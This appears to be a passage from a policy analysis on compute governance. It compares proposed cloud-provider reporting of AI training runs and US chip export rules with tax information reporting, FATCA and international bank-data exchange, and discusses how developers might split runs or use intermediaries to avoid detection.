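Provider reports could still help with this problem by giving the government time to prepare. If officials learn of a large run while it is under way, they can test the finished model and have perhaps half a year before similar abilities are free to download. This warning would help more with small actors than trying to count their chips, although the lag might differ for other dangerous abilities.

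### Adding up one customer's computing

Whether payments reach a threshold also depends on which ones the reporter adds together. The hospital has to add up everything it pays the carpenter in a calendar year, so four payments of $600 require a 1099. But if ten businesses each pay him $1,900, none of them files a form for any of the $19,000.

With wages, the Social Security number solves most of this problem. A nurse who earns $35,000 at one hospital and $25,000 at another gets two W-2s, and the IRS can use the number on both to add the wages up to $60,000. The hospitals don't have to know about each other. For some other forms, including the 1099-K, payers can check a name and number against IRS records before they file, according to the IRS's *Reporting requirements*.

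Cloud providers have no shared ID number for their customers. An honest company might rent 6 million chip-hours from each of three providers. Its total of 18 million would exceed the threshold of 14 million suggested earlier, but each provider would see only 6 million. The company may also rent under its own name from one provider, under a subsidiary's name from another, and through a reseller from the third.

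An American company already has a taxpayer number, and a law could require large customers to give it to every cloud provider they use, as a carpenter gives his to a hospital that hires him. But subsidiaries can have their own numbers, so providers would also have to establish who owns or controls each account. That is the harder part of a know-your-customer check, especially when the owner uses a foreign shell company.

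Somebody would then have to add up the reports, and a government office is a better choice than the providers, because Google would learn a lot about its rivals if providers shared customer data with each other. The office could add up only what it received, just as the IRS can't use a Social Security number to find ten payments that nobody reported. Providers would therefore have to report customers who use far less computing power than the size of run that worries the government.

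Lowering the limit to 1 million chip-hours, or about $2 million of spending, would be manageable. It would raise the earlier upper bound of about 12,500 reports a year to 175,000. By comparison, the IRS estimates that businesses filed 18.8 million 1099-NECs for 2024 just for payments between the old and new thresholds. The main drawback would be less confidentiality, since the office would hold records on thousands of companies that were doing nothing of interest to it. A rolling 12-month total would also work better than the calendar year used in tax law, because a training run can continue from one year into the next.

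### Splitting a run on purpose

Some developers might deliberately divide a run to stay below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to structuring, which means splitting bank deposits to avoid a report. American law makes structuring a crime even when the money was earned legally, and a law on training runs could similarly prohibit dividing a run to avoid a report. That would give developers who care about their reputation a reason not to try it, but officials would still need a way to detect it.

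Splitting a run between accounts at one provider would be relatively easy to detect, because the provider can see which of its machines exchange data. Splitting it between providers is harder to detect, but it is also more difficult because chips in ordinary large-scale training exchange results after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, one full exchange is about 20 gigabytes, which takes nearly three minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. With 500 billion parameters, it takes more than two hours. Large data centers have much faster connections, but the chips would still spend more time waiting than if they were in the same building.

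Researchers have reduced how often sites need to communicate by letting each one train its own copy of the model for a while before they combine their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the sites training INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024 needed to exchange results only once every 38 minutes. But copies that train separately for too long diverge and learn less from the same amount of computing.

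INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens. By the developer's formula, this is

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

or less than a thousandth of a 10^26 threshold. It shows that scattered chips can train a useful model, but it is poor evidence that they could train a frontier model. It is also two years old, which is a long time in this field.

A provider could look for unusual amounts of traffic between its machines and another company's. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that this might work but would be difficult unless providers shared information, and that developers could probably disguise the traffic. Billing records are harder to disguise, because the developer has to pay for the chips even if they rarely communicate. Ownership checks and pooled reports of chip-hours would therefore be a better defense than traffic analysis alone.

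*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a broader objection from Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require unrealistic control over all computers. He is right that a government can't follow every computer, but a reporting law wouldn't need to while the runs of interest take tens of millions of hours on specialised chips. His objection will become stronger if distributed training keeps improving, and the paper accepts that large runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

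### Why one missed run matters more than one missed wage

The IRS's misreporting rates of 1 percent with withholding and 6 percent without it are shares of dollars, averaged over a huge number of payments. A 6 percent rate could mean that everyone leaves out a little, or that a few people leave out everything. The rates therefore don't imply that provider reporting would reveal 94 to 99 percent of large training runs.

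The government also collects some of the missing tax later, with interest, so it loses little if the carpenter pays two years late. But a regulator that discovers a training run two years late may find that the model is already on thousands of computers.

If a country has n large runs a year and detects each one independently with probability d, the chance that it detects all of them is d^n:

| Chance of detecting each run | All 20 runs detected | All 50 runs detected |
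|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 94% | 86% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 94% | 29% | 5% |

With 20 runs a year and a 94 percent chance of detecting each, the government would miss an average of 1.2 runs a year. The 50-run column may soon be more realistic. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the number of runs above a fixed threshold grew as fast, 20 would become 50 in a year.

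The calculation understates the value of reporting in one way. Most missed runs would do no harm, and reporting that misses some runs could still prevent most of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 run in 100 produced a dangerous model. A government that knew of none of the 20 runs would have about an 18 percent chance each year of overlooking a dangerous one. With 94 percent detection, that chance would fall to 1.2 percent.

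The formula is also too generous because it treats all runs as equally easy to detect. Suppose 19 of the 20 runs belong to well-known developers who hide nothing, and the government has only a 40 percent chance of noticing the last one. Average detection would be 97 percent, but the government would probably miss the run most worth finding. Failures may also have a common cause. If one provider stopped reporting, the government could miss several runs at once, so the number of missed runs would vary more from year to year than the formula implies.

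### What random audits can find

The random audits behind the tax figures can measure cheating only if they include some of the people who cheat, and even in tax they may not include enough of them. The IRS warns that its samples of people with very high incomes are small, so they may miss the few returns with enormous misreporting, and the tax gap may be larger than it estimates.

If a country had only 40 large runs a year, inspecting five at random would give it a 12.5 percent chance of picking a particular false report. It could inspect all 40, but it still wouldn't learn much about how reliable the system was. If developers misreported 7 percent of runs on average, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of a year with no false reports (0.93^40 ≈ 0.055). By contrast, if 10,000 random tax audits found nothing wrong, a misreporting rate of even 0.1 percent would be very unlikely.

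The IRS corrects its estimates of underreported individual income tax for income that auditors miss, partly by comparing its best examiners with the others. The correction makes the estimates two to four times as large. With 40 runs, a regulator would have too few inspections to calculate such a correction.

Inspectors who choose runs at random from a list of reported runs can't pick an unreported one. The IRS has the same difficulty with people who file no return, and it estimates what they owe partly from information returns that third parties have filed about them. Providers' reports could similarly help inspectors find runs that developers don't report, but inspectors would still miss a run that neither the provider nor the developer reported.

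Inspectors could get around this by sampling chips instead of runs. If a provider has a million chips and an unreported run occupies 25,000 of them, each randomly chosen chip has a 2.5 percent chance of belonging to the run. The chance that a sample of 200 chips includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.975^200 ≈ 99.4%

Inspectors who sample a provider's chips would therefore be likely to pick one used in a large run, even if nobody had reported the run. They would still have to recognise the work as training and connect the chip to the rest of the run. They would also need a complete list of the provider's chips, which they could check against the chip makers' sales records. If a run were divided among ten providers, a sample at any one of them would be much less likely to include it.

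## Foreign customers and foreign providers

An American inspector can walk into a data center in Virginia and sample its chips, but would need the Malaysian government's permission to do the same in Malaysia. For training runs abroad, the sixth premise depends on who rents out the chips and who made them:

| Who trains the model | What gives the US government influence | Closest tax counterpart |
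|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer of a US provider | Its legal authority over the provider | Tax withheld from payments to foreigners |
| A customer of a foreign provider that uses US chips | The provider's need for more chips | Foreign banks' reports on their American customers |
| A customer of a foreign provider that uses other chips | Very little, unless the provider's government cooperates | Governments' exchange of bank reports |

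### Payments that leave the country

Suppose a retired teacher in Canada owns American shares that pay her $1,000 a year in dividends. She probably never files an American tax return, and the IRS can't easily audit her, so US law makes the payer withhold 30 percent of the dividends, or $300. The same rate applies to royalties, rents and some interest. The amount withheld is usually the teacher's whole tax, rather than an advance on a tax she works out later, as it is for the nurse.

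A treaty between the two countries cuts the rate on her dividends to 15 percent. To get the lower rate, she has to give the payer a form stating who she is and where she lives, so staying anonymous costs her $150 a year. The payer also files an information return about the payment.

An American cloud provider could likewise require proof of identity from its foreign customers. The government has the same power over Amazon wherever the customer is, and the 2024 proposed rule would have used that power to get reports on foreigners' training runs. The main weakness is that a foreign developer could rent through a company registered in Delaware, and the provider might mistake the developer for an American customer. The teacher could try something similar by having an American friend hold the shares and claim to own them.

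### Foreign banks as reporters

If the teacher holds her shares through a Swiss bank, the American payer sees only the bank. In 2001 the IRS began relying on foreign banks that signed agreements to act as "qualified intermediaries". Such a bank checks its customers' identities itself and tells the payer how much tax to withhold in total. It has to report Americans who own US securities to the IRS but doesn't have to name its foreign customers.

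The Swiss bank UBS signed one of these agreements, and some of its bankers then helped American customers put their accounts in the names of foreign shell companies, so that on paper the accounts no longer belonged to Americans. In 2009 UBS admitted its part in the scheme and paid $780 million, and it later handed over details of about 4,450 accounts. Much of the evidence came from Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who went to prison for his role and later received a $104 million whistleblower award. The case fits the theory that large firms find it hard to cheat because any employee might talk, but it took years for an employee to do so.

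Congress responded in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to look for American customers and report their balances and income. If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30 percent of the US dividends and interest they send it, including money that belongs to the bank's other customers.

The threatened loss is far larger than what a bank gains by hiding one customer's account. Suppose a bank receives $100 million a year in US dividends and interest and earns $10,000 a year from an American who is hiding an account. Refusing to report would cost the bank and its customers up to $30 million a year, or 3,000 times what it earns from the American.

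The United States used FATCA to threaten foreign banks into reporting, but many could not comply at first because their own countries' privacy laws prohibited it. The United States therefore also needed foreign governments to change the law, and it negotiated agreements with more than 100 of them. Most of these governments collect the reports from their banks and forward them to the IRS.

An American who hides money in a tax haven often invests it back in US shares, where it looks like foreign investment. In a 2020 paper, Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Kevin Markle found that investment in US shares from tax havens fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion after FATCA took effect, which suggests that some Americans stopped investing this way. They also found signs that people had moved money into houses and art, which foreign banks don't report.

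The IRS was slow to use the reports. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the agency had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and still wasn't ready to enforce it, partly because many reports had no valid taxpayer number. A government that collected reports from foreign cloud providers would have similar trouble identifying customers who use a different company name in each country.

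### Where the deposits went

FATCA mostly serves the United States, while the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014, serves more than 100 countries. Under the standard, a bank asks each customer where they are resident for tax and reports foreign residents' accounts to its own government, which passes the information to the customer's country of residence. Governments do this without any threat of withholding because they receive information in return, as when France and Germany report on each other's residents. According to the OECD, governments exchanged information on about 134 million accounts in 2023.

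Two groups of economists have estimated the effect using central banks' statistics on deposits held across borders. Pierce O'Reilly, Kevin Parra Ramirez and Michael Stemmer of the OECD found in 2019 that automatic exchange of information was associated with a fall of about 22 percent in foreigners' deposits in international financial centers. In 2020 Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage put the fall in tax havens at a little more than 10 percent. They also found that deposits rose in the United States, the largest financial center that has never joined the standard, so some of the money had apparently moved there.

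Savers responded faster to an earlier European scheme. From July 2005, Switzerland and several other havens withheld tax on interest earned by savers living in the European Union. The economist Niels Johannesen found that these savers' Swiss deposits fell by 30 to 40 percent within about two quarters, relative to those of other foreigners, who did not face the tax. His evidence suggests that little of the money returned to the savers' home countries. Some savers moved it to havens outside the scheme, and others transferred their accounts to offshore companies, which the tax did not cover.

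These figures measure compliance only indirectly. A saver who starts declaring money held in Switzerland improves compliance without changing deposits, while one who moves the money to Panama reduces Swiss deposits without improving compliance. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households still held the equivalent of about 10 percent of world GDP offshore, much the same as a decade earlier, but that the share escaping tax had fallen by a factor of about three. The estimate is rough because nobody can observe undeclared wealth. If it is approximately right, reporting improved compliance far more than the fall in deposits implies.

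Training runs are harder to move abroad than money. A tax haven can take in another billion dollars without building anything, but a country that wanted to host unreported training would need chips, buildings and power, which take time to acquire and attract attention. Running and cooling 25,000 H100s takes roughly 35 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use. However, such a country could do serious harm with only one or two customers.

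### The export rule of November 2026

The United States has no equivalent of FATCA for computing, but a new export rule puts similar pressure on foreign data centers. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced American chip could often rent one. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity is not subject to export controls.

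The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this for many data centers outside the United States. The rule took effect on November 19 and added 15 C.F.R. § 744.24 to the export regulations. It controls the chips rather than the rental contract, so a company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, or to re-export or transfer it abroad, if it knows the chip is going to a data center that will supply a lot of computing to certain foreign companies.

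If a Japanese company wants to buy 2,000 H100s for a data center in Osaka and plans to rent 900 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shanghai, the seller and the buyer both have to consider several things.

The rule covers customers whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A subsidiary registered in Singapore is therefore covered if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai. This blocks the simplest way to use shell companies as UBS's customers did. But the owners could still move the headquarters or arrange for an apparently independent company to rent the chips, so under the rule, data centers and chip exporters are also expected to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control.

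The computing threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip capacity in US export controls. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the seller needs a licence for 900 of them (about 14.2 million TPP), but this part of the rule would not apply to 700 (about 11.1 million). The preamble refers to supplying "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so a cautious operator with several Chinese customers would count the total computing it supplies to all of them.

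**Linked data centers.** The Japanese company can't avoid the threshold by putting 450 chips in Osaka and 450 in Tokyo if the two data centers are linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep the computing they do for Chinese customers separate.

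The licence requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge" at the time of the sale. The word has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposed rule, so a seller that never asks who will use 2,000 chips is taking a risk, though one that asks and is told a convincing lie may not have violated the requirement.

If the Osaka data center at first serves only Japanese banks and later rents 900 chips to the Shanghai company's subsidiary, it needs a licence at that point. A new owner would also need a licence in that case, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

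**Existing customers.** A data center that was already supplying this much computing to such companies has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions", meaning the bureau could cut off its supply of chips.

Officials decide applications case by case. They exempt commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. To use this exemption, a data center would have to know what its customer's chips are doing, which is again the problem of workload classification. A customer could claim to run a recommender system while training a language model on the same chips.

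The rule also requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the shipments are reported monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Those reports could help officials keep a list of where the chips are, which inspectors would need before they could sample them, but the reports would not show what anyone trained on the chips.

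### What 12 million TPP can train

For each number format, a chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The official figure is the highest of the results. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

An H100 is about half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so the chip's TPP is the same for both formats. TPP is also easy to add up, because a data center's total depends only on which chips it has.

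Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. With the round figures from the earlier examples, a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilization, they would perform

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years. Even a run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take slightly more than a year. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times.

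The rule's threshold of about 760 chips is therefore very low for a rule about training frontier models. California's SB 1047 set its cluster threshold at roughly 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times as many. A customer renting 760 chips all year would pay about $13 million at $2 per chip-hour and use about 6.7 million chip-hours, less than half the 14 million suggested earlier as a limit for provider reports.

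A low threshold makes sense if the government wants to restrict more than the largest runs. The bureau's stated purpose covers running models as well as training them, and 760 chips can run a finished model for many users or carry out many experiments. A low threshold also makes it less useful to split chips among data centers. To assemble 25,000 chips while keeping each data center below the threshold, a Chinese company would need at least 33 of them, and they might count as one if the company linked them to train a single model.

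But the rule does not require anyone to add up what one customer rents from unrelated providers. A company could rent 700 chips from each of 30 providers and use all 21,000 to run models or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. That work needs much less communication between sites than ordinary training does.

### Chips compared with dollars

FATCA and the chip rule both give foreign companies a reason to check their customers on behalf of the United States, by controlling something those companies need. FATCA uses American dividends and interest, and the chip rule uses American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in announcing the chip rule, attributes its text to the National Security Council and the Treasury, which is also responsible for FATCA.

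A bank that stops reporting under FATCA in 2027 could lose 30 percent of its US dividends and interest that year, because those payments recur. Chips are a one-time purchase, so a data center that already has 5,000 of them can keep renting them out after the United States refuses to sell it more. The threat of refusing sales therefore works best on companies that want to expand or will soon need to replace old hardware. Officials could punish a violation in other ways, but a foreign company with no American business may not care much about an American fine.

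The chip rule is also harder on the intermediary than FATCA is. FATCA normally lets a bank keep its American customers as long as it reports them, although some banks closed those customers' accounts to avoid the trouble. The Osaka data center may not get a licence, and it would then lose nearly $16 million a year in rent on the 900 chips, at $2 per chip per hour. It therefore has a much stronger reason to hide the customer than it would if it only had to file a report. A rule that let foreign providers buy American chips if they reported every very large customer would be closer to FATCA and probably easier to enforce.

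Such a rule would still need help from other governments, as FATCA did. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy. The first responses were cooperative, at least in public. Malaysia's trade minister said data center operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). It was still studying the details.

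Both countries have a lot to lose from either choice. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the rule threatens projects that depend on demand from Chinese companies. A bank in a small country could usually comply with FATCA without losing many customers, since few of them were American. A Malaysian data center built for Chinese customers would have more trouble replacing them, although the general shortage of computing capacity should help.

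### The list of intended users

Another export rule, from January 2026, calls for information closer to a provider's report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials approve exports to China case by case for chips with less than 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. Officials previously reviewed these exports with a presumption of denial.

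To qualify, an exporter must describe how the buyer will check its customers and keep out prohibited ones, such as military users. It must also list any customers expected to rent the chips remotely who are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other places. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will, without the bureau's agreement, pass on models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application.

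This is a real know-your-customer duty, but the list names only intended users, and officials receive it before the chips leave the United States. That makes it more like the nurse's W-4, which describes what the nurse expects, than the W-2, which reports what happened. An exporter could submit an accurate list in March, and the data center could have entirely different customers by September. The application does not require regular reports of who used the chips, for how many hours, or whether they trained a model.

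The information also reaches the government through more parties. A hospital reports wages it paid, whereas a chip exporter reports what its customer says about that customer's own customers. The exporter wants the sale and the buyer wants the chips, so neither gains much by finding a reason for the government to refuse the sale.

The bureau was stricter about who checks the hardware. An outside laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States and confirm their specifications. The laboratory must have American headquarters, hold no financial stake in any party to the transaction, and gain nothing from the export except its fee. Officials therefore have independent evidence of how fast the chips are, but must rely on companies with a stake in the sale to learn who will use them. For a government worried about training runs, knowing who will use the chips is at least as important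 as knowing how fast they are.

A similar independence requirement for customer checks would be practical because transactions are so few. The bureau expected the January rule to produce about 100 additional licence applications a year. Six months after delivery, an outside auditor could compare each buyer's list of intended users with its billing records, and the bureau could refuse further chips to buyers whose lists proved false.

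### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is an early warning that an intermediary's word may be unreliable. The company is under two separate suspicions. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) says it is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have ended up in China.

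If Megaspeed only rented out chips before November 19, it may have done nothing illegal, and the affair mainly shows how large the gap in the law was. Physically sending restricted chips to China without a licence would be much more serious, because it would mean that an intermediary had deceived the authorities about where its chips were, which is easier to check than what they were computing. Neither suspicion is proof, and the difference matters for deciding whether a government could rely on such companies to report.

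At an illustrative price of $40,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, enough for twelve simultaneous training runs of 25,000 chips each. One dishonest computing company could hide a large part of a country's frontier training, whereas each of the thousands of accounts that UBS's bankers hid cost the US government a limited amount of tax.

Stan calls Megaspeed a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it Chinese. Under the new rule, a customer's status depends on where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered, which can be hard to determine when a company has offices, investors and managers in several countries. Banks face the same problem when they work out who really owns a company that opens an account.

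The seller's commercial interest also raises doubts about its independence. Export law relies on the seller's knowledge much as wage reporting relies on the employer's, but Nvidia was also earning money from every chip it sold. A $12 billion sale would give any chip maker a reason not to ask too many questions.

Megaspeed's data centers are hard to hide. Garekar's (2026) *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* includes a photograph of a large site that Megaspeed was building in Malaysia. But finding out who rented the chips, and for what, would require access to the company's records.

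### Chips that never leave the United States

The November rule applies when someone exports a chip or moves it to a new user or use abroad. A chip that an American manufacturer sells to a data center in Virginia has not left the country, so the rule appears not to apply even if a Chinese company rents it. This leaves a gap where the US government has the most authority over the provider.

The Remote Access Security Act is meant to give Commerce power over the rental of chips, so that it no longer has to base its control on their export. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), the bill would prohibit foreign entities from remotely accessing controlled technology through a cloud network without a licence.

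The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by a large majority. The Senate then sent it to its Banking Committee, which also has a version that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists Senate passage as pending. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any version that has not become law by then will lapse.

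If the bill became law, it would control access but would not require providers to report training runs generally. A provider would have to know enough about a foreign customer to decide whether the customer needed a licence. It would not have to tell Commerce about an American customer's run, or about a Canadian customer's enormous run if that customer needed no licence or already had one. Licence applications could include some of the facts covered by the 2024 proposed rule, such as the expected size of the run, but officials would receive them only from customers who applied.

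### When the chips come from somewhere else

The United States has little influence over a provider that doesn't need American chips. This is the strongest objection to using export rules to build a worldwide reporting system, and it has become more serious as China has developed its own AI chips.

American export law covers chips designed in the United States and many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a designer in China can't avoid the law simply by ordering its chips from a factory in Taiwan. The November rule tightens this control by making it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to show that an advanced chip from a foreign factory is not meant for AI data centers.

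A foreign provider can try to escape US reporting rules by having its chips made in China. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export rules, because the chips had probably been designed or produced with American technology. The warning may deter a bank or cloud provider that does business in the United States, but it is unlikely to deter a Chinese provider with Chinese customers. The bureau also has no practical way to make that provider file reports.

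Developers can still carry out large training runs on slower chips. If a Chinese chip did half as many operations per second as an H100, a developer could use 50,000 of them instead of 25,000, or let the run take twice as long. The developer would pay more for electricity, and coordinating so many chips would be harder. These difficulties limit how many large runs China can carry out, but a government that wants to know about every dangerous run can't assume that none will happen there.

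Even without a provider's report, other governments' intelligence agencies can estimate how much computing a country has. A data center with 50,000 chips uses a lot of power and is visible from the air, and factories can produce only so many chips a year. The agencies would have much more trouble telling whether a particular building was used all spring to train one enormous model or to answer millions of users' questions. The sixth premise therefore mostly fails for developers in this position. They are not obviously few or harmless, and other means of detection reveal their capacity better than their training runs.

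Export controls may also make the group larger. Every Chinese company that can't rent American chips becomes a possible customer for Chinese ones, and its money helps Chinese manufacturers improve. FATCA has not had a comparable weakness, because even people with good reasons to avoid American reporting have found few substitutes for American financial markets. Asking foreign providers for reports instead of denying them chips would give customers less reason to switch. But it would not suit a government that mainly wants to slow Chinese AI, and the stated purpose of the November rule is to slow AI development by companies in countries of concern.

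The alternative is a system more like the Common Reporting Standard, in which each government would collect reports from its own cloud providers and exchange them with other governments. This would work regardless of who made the chips. China already exchanges bank information under the standard, so its government accepts automatic exchange in at least one field. The United States has not joined the standard.

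The bargain would be harder to strike for computing. When France tells Germany about a German saver's account, Germany can collect more tax, and France expects the same in return. A report on a training run brings in no revenue, and it reveals to another government, possibly a military rival, how much computing a developer is using and when a new model might appear. Governments could limit the exchange to the existence, location and number of chips of very large runs, and leave out the developer's code and the model. But each would still have to trust the other to report its own most sensitive runs, including those on government computers, which may have no independent cloud provider to report them.
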